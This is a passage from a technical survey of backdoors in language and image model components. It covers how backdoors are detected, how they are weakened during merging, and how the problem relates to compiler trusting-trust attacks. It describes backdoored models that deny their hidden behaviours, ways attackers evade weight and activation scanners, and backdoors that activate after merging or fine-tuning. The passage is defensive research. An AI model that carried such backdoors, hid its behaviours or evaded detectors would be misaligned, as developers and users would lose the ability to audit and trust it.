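The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of such memorisation. An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no examples to memorise. The scanner was also tested only on fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether poisoned examples still leak after a merge has shrunk the donor's update.

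Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the search but less true of the final test, which measures either how similar the answers become or how often the code contains security flaws. Those measures suit the two behaviours they had planted, but a backdoor that switches off refusals and gives a different answer each time would probably need another measure.

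### Statistics on weights

The operators of a hub with thousands of adapters may prefer to scan them without running the model. This is possible because an adapter file contains the whole weight update.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. Any update matrix is a sum of separate patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. A simple rule may put most of the update's strength into one pattern. One measure of this is

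concentration = largest singular value / sum of all singular values

An update with strengths 4, 3 and 3 has a concentration of 0.4, while one with strengths 8, 1 and 1 has 0.8. The scanner calculates concentration and four other statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. A simple classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, combines the 20 numbers into a score.

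The researchers built a separate scanner for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested each scanner on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters left out of its training. All three scanners classified every adapter correctly. However, the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and range of poisoning rates as those in training, so the test mainly shows that the scanners recognise familiar attacks. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the scanner.

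An attacker could evade the scanner by leaving the attention matrices unchanged. The LoRATK attack described earlier takes someone else's useful adapter and adds a backdoor that changes only feed-forward matrices. If the original adapter changes only attention matrices, the scanner would measure only the clean part. Adding statistics for the feed-forward matrices would close this gap.

Lelle also tried weight statistics on the poisoned prompt-injection classifiers. The best one measured how much the size of the update varied across the adapter's 196 matrices. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC was only 64%, and no other statistic exceeded 70%.

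Detection failed on the large model because changing the random seed could alter the statistic more than the backdoor did. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of that spread on the large one. Two clean adapters for the large model could therefore differ more from each other than from a backdoored one.

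Lelle found that the size of the update worked best and that concentration was little better than chance, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size to be the weakest signal and concentration much stronger. The studies used different triggers, tasks and layers, any of which might explain the disagreement. Weight scanning therefore seems to need recalibration for each base model, and sometimes for each type of adapter. For example, Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 one.

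### Behavioural probing

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter, placing each of 21 phrases before known prompt injections and counting how often the classifier then labels the injections harmless. A high average rate across the phrases suggests a backdoor with a broad trigger, and a single phrase with a rate far above the average suggests a narrow trigger.

The table shows how many poisoned adapters each method caught, at thresholds that flagged no clean adapter. "Related phrases" resemble the trigger but do not include it.

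| Base model | Probing with related phrases | Probing without related phrases | Best weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 25–26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 6 | – | 9 of 19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The poisoned adapters that probing missed were all trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. The probing thresholds from the small Qwen model worked unchanged on the other two models, but the weight statistic that worked best on the small Qwen model was close to guessing on Llama and had to be replaced. The results support Lelle's conclusion that probing transfers better between models, although they come from few adapters.

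Lelle knew which wrong answer to count when probing, because a prompt-injection detector can make only one kind of mistake that helps an attacker. Probing would often lack this advantage. It also depends on the choice of phrases. When Lelle planted a different trigger made of common English words, no phrase in the standard set came close to it, and the measure for narrow triggers failed completely.

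With a general chat model, an investigator may not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained to deny it. An AI investigator questioned the model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

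Investigations that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. With this tool, more than 80% of investigations succeeded on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, which is closer to how people usually fine-tune chat models.

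Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best conversational ones. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of denial training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes did not use a helpful tool, or failed to draw the right conclusion from what it revealed.

These figures probably overstate how well the same investigator would find a backdoor. Most of the behaviours appear in ordinary answers or when the right subject comes up, whereas a backdoor can depend on an arbitrary string that nobody would type. The researchers also told the investigator that someone had planted a behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model.

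### Reading internal activations

As a model processes a request, each layer produces numbers called activations, which may reveal a backdoor before the model answers. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to distinguish two states of the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that predicted when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger.

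Such a probe could help an operator stop a triggered request, but it does not show a hub what the trigger is. It might also fail on another model family, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when triggered, some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. The researchers could make this comparison because they knew the trigger, which an investigator usually doesn't. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

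*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A filter that checks activations for signs of harmfulness could therefore miss such requests.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean public model, so they do not need to know in advance what to look for. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts do not contain the trigger. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the largest remaining differences.

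One test backdoor responded to expressions of obsessive love for Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter produced the largest difference between the two models' activations. It contained no obsessive messages, so it did not trigger the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from this result which subject to explore.

The method ranked related prompts better than chance on all eight backdoored models tested. On a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, it scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and chance gives about 0.17. Such a trigger has few naturally similar prompts that could reveal it. Prompts containing the actual triggers stood out much more, but an investigator would not have those. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

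The method does not establish whether a given model is backdoored. Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, and the paper reports no false alarm rate. Harmless differences in how two models handle sensitive requests can also move those requests up the ranking.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide from the method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. In a milder version, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor worked on 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor, but an investigator might well stop before the 31st group, and the milder version is still useful to an attacker who can try again.

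### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one part in 1,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 95% of bad parts and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. These rates are invented, since nobody knows how many public parts contain backdoors. For 100,000 parts, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
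| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 flagged parts, 95 are bad, or about one in 22. A hub that deleted every flagged part would mostly delete clean parts from honest uploaders. The detector is still useful because it reduces the number of parts that need a closer look by 98%. If a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes checked the flagged parts, about 90 bad parts and 40 clean ones would remain flagged.

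For half of the flagged parts to be bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A test with no false alarms must include about 3,000 clean parts to show that the rate is that low. None of the studies above tested nearly that many. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of 20%. Each adapter scanner built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of 50 clean adapters, which is compatible with about 6%. Lelle chose thresholds just high enough to clear four clean adapters, so having no false alarms on those four is not evidence of a low rate.

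A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the example, an unflagged part has about a one in 20,000 chance of containing a backdoor, but this assumes that the detector catches 95% of the backdoors attackers actually upload. If attackers switch to a kind it cannot detect, an unflagged part is about as likely to contain a backdoor as it was before the scan.

### Testing before and after combination

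Behavioural tests on a donor can miss a combination-activated backdoor, because the donor does nothing wrong on its own. Chen and colleagues tested their prepared donors with BEAT, a detector that checks whether a given request contains a trigger. BEAT joins the request to a harmful question that the model normally refuses, and measures how much the model's answer changes. The change is large if the request contains a trigger that switches off refusals.

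They gave it 200 harmful requests, half of them with the trigger. The table shows the AUROC for each model.

| Model family | Base model | Prepared donor | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 50% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 57% | 96% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 75% | 51% | 100% |

BEAT did little better than guessing on the donor, which is expected when the trigger has no visible effect, but it separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly on the merged model.

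The advice to run detectors again after a merge is sound, but the experiment shows only that an operator could filter out triggered requests while the model is in use. BEAT could recognise these requests because the researchers supplied them. A developer who does not know the trigger would have to find it before BEAT could reveal the backdoor.

Breaker tokens, the planted vocabulary entries that become active after a transplant, also go undetected in the donor. Liu and colleagues tried filters that look for unusual statistics in the planted token's embedding row, but these missed it. A simpler check should work after the transplant. The token does harm only by appearing in the output, so a developer can count how often each new token appears in answers to ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues describe holding back new rows until they pass such a test.

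Components are worth testing before they are merged, even if the combined model will also be tested, because merging destroys some of the evidence. A scanner can examine a separate adapter's update directly. After a merge of five adapters, subtracting the base model gives only their combined update, in which one adapter's unusual statistics may no longer show. It makes sense, then, to scan weights before merging and to test behaviour after merging and again after any later fine-tuning or rounding of the weights.

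### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even much better detectors could not find some backdoors. The proof covers two kinds of investigator.

Some investigators can only submit inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. An attacker can hide a backdoor from them using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. If an input carries a valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to its values, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. To find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, an investigator would have to forge a signature. The proof of this covers any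 classifier, but someone who could read the network might notice the added check.

The other kind of investigator also has the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only certain simple models, whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Detecting the difference is at least as hard as solving certain mathematical problems that modern cryptography relies on, so no efficient test can do it if those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

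Later work extended these results and found limits to them. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues covered deeper networks by assuming that the attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that its workings stay hidden. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a defender who must decide whether an input is a trigger, when the attacker cannot choose the trigger freely. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, but that, under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general circuits.

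Ordinary backdoors may still be detectable, because attackers who poison training data leave the traces described above. The strongest constructions require the attacker to build the model in a special way. Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable, and a developer who controls the choice of random numbers can block the second construction.

An investigator of reused parts can also often compare them with the public base model. If a donor is presented as a fine-tuned version of a known model, subtracting the known model's weights from the donor's reveals every changed weight. Subtraction doesn't show what the changes do, but an added signature check could be hard to pass off as ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison isn't possible in the second construction, because the attacker supplies the whole random layer and there is no earlier version to subtract.

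### Identical outputs, different futures

Tests of a released model can miss behaviour that later fine-tuning switches on, as the FAB attack showed. More tests of the model's outputs would not help, because two models can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output for an input x is a × b × x. If both weights are 1 in one version, and they are 10 and 0.1 in another, the product is 1 in both, so no input can distinguish them. The same fine-tuning step can still change their outputs by different amounts.

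Now train each version for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. With half the squared error as the measure of error and a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| | Balanced version | Unbalanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before | x | x |
| Weights after | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Output after | 1.21x | 11.01x |

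The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the weight of 10 causes a large change in the weight of 0.1. A training step that leaves the other version close to its old behaviour therefore changes this one elevenfold.

*LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, an undated online post, describes a general version of this result. For any model that passes a set of behavioural tests, there is another with identical outputs that fails them after one training step. The researchers also trained language models that behaved well until a single update on 32 harmless examples. The author thinks such models are unlikely to arise by accident.

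The result shows that no number of tests on a model's present outputs can guarantee its future behaviour. Reading the weights may still reveal a backdoor, and in the small example the 10 and 0.1 would look odd next to a pair of ones. A developer can also apply the same trial update to the suspect donor and a clean one and compare the results, but this tests only that update, and different data could have another effect.

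Clean donors can also help locate a backdoor. Lelle took a poisoned adapter whose backdoor worked on 73% of a small set of triggered inputs, and replaced the outputs of one feed-forward matrix in each of four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter. The success rate fell to 3%. Replacing one of the attention outputs in the same way never brought it below 47%. This test needs the trigger. Comparisons without it are harder because clean donors also differ from one another. On the larger Qwen model, those differences hid the backdoor from every weight statistic Lelle tried.

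## Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A developer often can't tell which donor in a merge has a backdoor, or whether any does. Several methods try to make the merged model safe anyway by changing its weights in ways that should weaken any backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Merging as a remedy

The simplest such method is merging itself, which shrinks every donor's update. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes using it to weaken backdoors in text classifiers. The developer downloads other models from public hubs and averages their weights with the suspect model's. These models may contain backdoors too, as long as their triggers differ. In an average of four models for the same task, each backdoor keeps a quarter of its strength, while the ability that all four share remains. According to Pawlak and colleagues' summary of the result, merging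 several backdoored models sometimes cancelled all of their backdoors.

Merging weakens backdoors that need most of their donor's update, as a plain BadNets patch does. It often fails against attacks designed to survive merging, such as BadMerging and Merge Hijacking. It also requires the models' backdoors to differ, because two backdoors with inherent triggers may reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. Merging switches on a combination-activated backdoor such as SMOKE.

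### Resetting suspicious weights

Some backdoors survive averaging even though nobody designed them to. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six CLIP image classifiers, four of them backdoored with TrojViT, an existing attack. The table gives the attack success rates on the four backdoored classifiers' tasks, with their own method, defence-aware merging, in the last column.

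| Task | Clean donor alone | Bad donor alone | Simple average | AdaMerging, by layer | Defence-aware merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20.8% | 98.6% | 68.2% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Cars | 2.4% | 99.6% | 53.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Aerial scenes | 42.1% | 98.4% | 80.2% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Satellite images | 24.4% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 82.6% |

Clean donors also assigned some triggered pictures to the attacker's class, so a rate close to the one in the first column means the backdoor has little visible effect left. AdaMerging removed two of the four backdoors as a side effect.

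Defence-aware merging also resets some weights to their values in the base model. For each task, the software searches for a single disturbance that changes the model's answers when added to any picture, and uses it as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. One mask resets the entries of the weight updates that contribute most to the model's response to this disturbance. A second mask resets entries where the donors' tasks interfere with one another. The software adjusts the two masks in turn, because each reset may also remove something useful. The developer needs pictures from every task, but not their labels.

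The gains are modest. A similar method that uses only the interference mask left an average attack success rate of 44.5% on the four attacked tasks, and the backdoor mask lowered it to 34.0%. Accuracy over all six tasks fell from 86.6% to 85.9%. With two backdoored donors instead of four, the backdoor mask lowered the attack success rate from 70.8% to 64.5%, still far above the clean donors' 33.2%.

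Adding clean donors for the attacked tasks helped more than the masks did. In the experiment with two bad donors, defence-aware merging left an average attack success rate of 35.8% over all six tasks. When Yang and colleagues added a clean donor for each attacked task, averaging the models as Arora and colleagues did gave 29.5%. Defence-aware merging with the same extra donors gave 24.5%, about the same as clean donors alone. A developer who can find a second model for the same task from an unrelated source can therefore weaken backdoors of this kind fairly effectively and with little effort.

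Yang and colleagues also tested their method against BadMerging, which raised the average success rate only from 35.8% to 36.4%. They count this as a successful defence, but they don't report a rate for BadMerging in the same merge without the defence, so it is unclear how much the defence contributed.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues weaken an unknown backdoor by subtracting a known one. The developer plants a simple backdoor, triggered by a white square, in a model of their own, calculates its backdoor vector, v, and subtracts a multiple of it from the merged model:

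new target = merged model − λ × v

The developer doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data, but the method can work only if v points partly in the same direction as the unknown backdoor's vector. BadNets and BadMerging triggers look quite different, yet the average cosine similarity between their backdoor vectors was 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on ImageNet-100.

A little geometry shows why partial similarity is a problem. Suppose that the two vectors have the same length, that the merged model contains the unknown one at full strength, and that their cosine similarity is s. After the subtraction,

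strength left in the unknown backdoor's direction = 1 − λs

change in other directions = λ√(1 − s²)

For a similarity of 0.5, this gives:

| λ | Backdoor strength left | Change in other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.73 |

Cancelling the backdoor completely requires a side effect larger than the backdoor vector, which could damage ordinary abilities. If the similarity is zero, subtraction adds the side effect without weakening the unknown backdoor. Real attack success rates follow this pattern only loosely.

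The cosine between two backdoor vectors also can't fully predict whether one backdoor will affect the other, because the cosine is the same in either order but the effect can differ. Pawlak and colleagues found that adding a BadNets vector strengthened BadMerging, but adding a BadMerging vector did not strengthen BadNets.

They tested the defence in merges of one bad donor and nine clean ones for the same task, with λ at 0.5. These are the attack success rates before and after subtraction:

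| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 27.3% → 11.1% | 84.0% → 50.7% |
| Sparse vector from three comparisons | 79.7% → 47.1% | 99.7% → 96.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. Lowering λ to 0.1 avoided any loss of accuracy but hardly weakened BadMerging, which still succeeded 25.6% of the time on CIFAR-100. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline for further research, not a final solution.

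Subtraction did much worse in a later test by Zhu and colleagues. They merged donors for six different tasks, with a BadMerging attack on the car task, and chose a λ of 2 after tuning. The attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%. With the larger image encoder ViT-L/14, subtraction raised the success rate from 85.0% to 90.3%. The donors and strengths differ from those in the original tests, which may partly explain the worse results. Given the geometry, a large loss of accuracy is expected at such a high λ.

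### Mixing in a protective update

Zhu and colleagues propose a different remedy, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). They train an extra update to resist trigger-like features and mix it into the merged model:

new target = base + (1 − α) × merged update + α × protective update

This is the same as (1 − α) × merged model + α × protective model. To make the protective model, the developer:

1. finds directions in the merged model's features that contribute little to classifying ordinary pictures, since a hidden trigger probably acts along these;
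2. learns a set of extra inputs that push the merged model's features strongly in those directions, as a substitute for the trigger;
3. trains the protective model to classify pictures correctly with and without those inputs, while blending its features with those of the merged model.

The third step prepares the protective model for mixing. Suppose that on a triggered picture the merged model scores the attacker's class 6 points above the right one, and the protective model scores the right class 8 points higher. If features and scores mix linearly, the attacker's class leads by

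6 × (1 − α) − 8 × α = 6 − 14α

and the right class wins when α exceeds about 0.43. The reasoning is the same as for the attacker's threshold in BadMerging, except that the defender now chooses the coefficient. When Zhu and colleagues left out the training on blended features, the attack still succeeded 39.9% of the time.

With that training, the method removed nearly all of each backdoor:

| Test | Attack success | Average accuracy |
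|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, full fine-tuning | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |
| BadMerging, larger encoder | 85.0% → 0.9% | 65.0% → 61.9% |
| BadMerging, two bad donors | 91.9% → 5.3% | 69.0% → 67.7% |
| LoBAM, LoRA | 86.1% → 3.8% | 58.4% → 54.5% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 100% → 2.4% | 62.7% → 57.1% |

The 5.3% overstates how much of the backdoor was left. It is the average of 0.7% on cars and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a clean donor alone gave the attacker's class on 10.6% of triggered pictures.

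In the first test, the trigger also fooled the car donor alone 79.3% of the time, although that donor had no planted backdoor. LFPM must therefore have repaired much of the weakness already in the base model.

In the same test, the loss of accuracy was uneven across the six tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by no more than 3 points on each of the other four. The researchers trained the protective update on 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, which mostly shows everyday objects and animals. Those photographs probably did little to preserve accuracy on satellite images and traffic signs. A developer could add pictures from the affected tasks, if any are available.

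LFPM's advantage is also smaller for LoRA donors. Against LoBAM, an older training method called sharpness-aware minimisation performed almost the same as LFPM when combined with the same trigger substitute. It left an attack success rate of 3.2% and an accuracy of 53.7%.

The theory behind the method relies on cross-task linearity, which means that averaging weights is nearly equivalent to averaging features. After training the protective model, Zhu and colleagues found that this held only for α between about 0.6 and 1, yet they used 0.5 against BadMerging. The evidence that the method works at that value therefore comes from their experiments rather than the theory.

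In the adapted attack in the last row of the table, the attacker knew about the defence, so they made triggered pictures produce features similar to those of ordinary pictures from the target class and trained the backdoor to work at every blend of backdoored and clean features. Subtraction left this attack's success rate at 80.1%. A harder test would let the attacker build a protective update like the defender's and train the backdoor against it.

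### Scoring the sources of an image generator

The methods above rely on a classifier's answers, which an image generator doesn't produce. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a defence for diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A backdoored model produces a fixed picture, such as one of a hat, when the starting noise contains the trigger.

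The defender needs the donor models, a trusted model from which they were all fine-tuned, and a few clean pictures. The researchers used eight pictures for CIFAR-10 and four for CelebA-HQ, a collection of faces. For each donor and each block of layers, the software removes the donor's contribution to the block and measures how the output changes, first with ordinary noisy pictures and then with four kinds of test pattern added. A block gets a high risk score if the patterns make this change larger and the extra change has a similar direction at different merging ratios. The score is lower if removing the contribution makes the model worse at cleaning up ordinary pictures.

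The software then reduces each source's coefficient, block by block:

new coefficient = intended coefficient × (1 − η × risk)

With an intended coefficient of 0.5, a risk of 0.8 and η at 1, the new coefficient is 0.1. The software does not give the removed share to the other sources, because they might be bad too. The merged model therefore moves towards the trusted one. The software tries five values of η and uses the largest one that raises the error on clean pictures by no more than 2%.

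Risk is relative to the other sources, so the source with the highest score receives a risk of at least 0.7 in every block, even if all the sources are clean. This did little harm in a merge of two clean sources, where the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, rose only from 50.4 to 51.2.

The researchers tested 14 merges. Simple averaging had already reduced the attack success rate to zero in ten of them, so the defence could lower it further only in the other four. The table gives results from one of the three random seeds.

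| Merge | Average: attack success | Average: FID | DiffSafeMerge: attack success | DiffSafeMerge: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR-10, one bad source | 100% | 429 | 0% | 50 |
| BadMerging, CIFAR-10, two bad sources | 100% | 434 | 0% | 60 |
| BadMerging, CelebA-HQ, two bad sources | 48% | 141 | 0% | 142 |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, two bad sources | 0.2% | 49 | 0% | 47 |

In the first two merges, the undefended model produced very poor pictures even without the trigger, so a developer would probably have rejected it. The backdoor in the fourth hardly worked. That leaves one merge in which the defence removed a substantial backdoor without changing picture quality much. In some of the others, the defence reduced quality. For example, the FID rose from 248 to 340 in a CelebA-HQ merge where averaging had already eliminated the backdoor.

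It is also unclear whether the risk scores are necessary. In the second merge in the table, reducing both sources equally brought the attack success rate to zero too, with a slightly better FID than the full method. The trusted model alone did about as well, although using it would mean discarding everything the sources had learned. The method was also sensitive to its settings, and the success rate could return to 100% with 16 clean pictures instead of eight, or with only two of the four test patterns.

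Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimised a bad source against the exact risk score, and the attack still never succeeded. But they do not report how often this optimised attack succeeds without the defence, so it may have failed because the attacker weakened the backdoor while trying to hide it.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success left | Accuracy lost | Tested against an attacker who knew the defence |
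|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with clean donors for the same task | Several such donors with the same base | Under 1% for BadNets; 27–84% for BadMerging with nine clean donors | None | Yes, and it often failed |
| Defence-aware merging | The donors, the base and unlabelled pictures for every task | 34–64% on attacked tasks, compared with 22–33% for clean donors | About 1 point | No |
| Subtraction | The base and data for planting a known backdoor | 11–51% for BadMerging in same-task merges; 64% in a mixed merge | Under 1 point; 21 points in the mixed merge | No attack aimed at it |
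| LFPM | The base, the merged model and 10,000 labelled pictures | 0.5–5% | 1–6 points | Yes, 2.4% left |
| DiffSafeMerge | The sources, a trusted model and a few clean pictures | 0% | Picture quality varied | Yes, in one merge |

The success rates come from different attacks and merges, so they don't give a strict ranking. LFPM has the strongest evidence, because Zhu and colleagues tested it with several merging methods, two encoders and an adapted attack. In their comparison, LFPM took about 19 minutes and subtraction took 3.7 hours, because subtraction requires training both a backdoored model and a clean one.

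Apart from plain merging, all these methods were tested only on image models. Adapting them to chat models would take more than new data, because a classifier has a right answer for each picture, while a backdoored chat model can misbehave in many ways. This makes it harder to train a protective update for a chat model. Li and colleagues, who designed TrojanMerge, point out that many defences exploit the traces that triggers leave. TrojanMerge has no trigger, so a defence that learns to resist a substitute trigger may not work against it.

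## What reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling prove about software

Detectors and repairs work on a finished file, but software engineers can also check where a file came from. They write programs as human-readable source code, which a compiler translates into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Security reviewers mostly read the source, so their conclusions hold for the executable only if the two correspond. A backdoor in the compiler can make the two differ without appearing in any source code.

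### A backdoor with no source

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the first public description of this problem to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who evaluated the Multics operating system for the US Air Force in 1974. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, so someone who altered its executable could make it insert the same alteration into every later version of itself. According to the history site Multicians, Karger and Schell gave this idea only a few lines in their report.

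*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) made the attack famous. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had read about it in the Air Force report and carried it out on the Unix C compiler. He introduced it with a harmless example of how a compiler can hold information that its source lacks. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept the code \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the executable that compiles the new source already contains the number.

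Thompson added code to the compiler to recognise when it was compiling the Unix login program and make the resulting program accept a password of his choice. He added more code to recognise the compiler's own source and insert both additions into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the additions from the source, because the executable would put them back whenever anyone used it to recompile the compiler.

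Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed anything wrong with Thompson's compiler. Wheeler writes that it fooled another group at Bell Labs, which never detected the attack. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and the group rebuilt it from assembly code, which happened to remove the backdoor. Attacks on compilers have also occurred outside laboratories. Wheeler cites Win32.Induc, a virus found in 2009 that modified Delphi compiler installations so that every program they compiled carried the virus.

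### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same file, bit for bit. People who don't trust the publisher can then build the program themselves and compare their copy with the published one. If someone broke into the publisher's build server and altered the executable, the two copies would differ.

Many builds fail this test for innocent reasons:

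| What varies | How it enters the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Some file formats record when compilation took place | Use a fixed date |
| File order | Different machines list the same source files in different orders | Sort the list |
| Randomness | A compiler picks at random between equally good instructions | Fix the random seed |
| Memory addresses | Some Java compilers sort part of their output by address | Sort by something stable |
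| Folder names | The compiler copies the name of the build folder into the executable | Use the same name or leave it out |

Reproducible builds have become much more common since Wheeler's experiments, when even Red Hat, the company behind the Fedora version of Linux, could not supply enough information to recreate Fedora's own C compiler. Bitcoin and the Tor Browser were early users. Debian, another version of Linux, has recommended since 2017 that all its packages build reproducibly, and in 2025 Fedora's developers set a goal of making 99% of packages reproducible. Such percentages depend on the test, because building a package twice on similar machines is easier than recreating, months later, the exact file that users downloaded.

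Reproducible builds do not stop Thompson's attack. If all the independent builders use the same corrupted compiler, they get the same corrupted executable, so the comparison succeeds.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first presented in 2005) explains why simpler remedies fail. Users who compile everything themselves still need a compiler, and it may be the corrupted one. They could compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler and compare the two executables, but different compilers almost never produce the same instructions, so a difference would not show that the suspect compiler was corrupted. No general method can decide whether two different executables behave identically.

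Diverse double-compiling (DDC) gets around this by compiling twice. Henry Spencer posted the idea online in 1998, and Wheeler named it, proved that it works and tested it. The checker needs the suspect executable, its source, the source of its parent (the compiler that supposedly built it) and a trusted compiler from elsewhere. The steps are:

1. Rebuild the suspect in the way its makers say they built it, and check that the same file comes out. This works like the control in an experiment, since it shows whether the checker has the right source, settings and tools. A corrupted compiler can pass it.
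2. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler. Call the result stage 1.
3. Compile the suspect's source with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will differ from the real parent because a different compiler produced it. But both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same bits when they compile the same code.

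As a toy example, suppose the suspect compiler is its own parent and its entire source is the text ABBA, which means "write 01 for A and 10 for B". An honest executable is then 01101001. The trusted compiler uses different but equivalent instructions, 00 for A and 11 for B. A corrupted version of the suspect adds a hidden 11 whenever it compiles itself.

| File | Compiler that produced it | Contents |
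|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Trusted compiler | 00111100 |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | 01101001 |
| Honest suspect | Its honest parent | 01101001 |
| Corrupted suspect | Its corrupted parent | 0110100111 |

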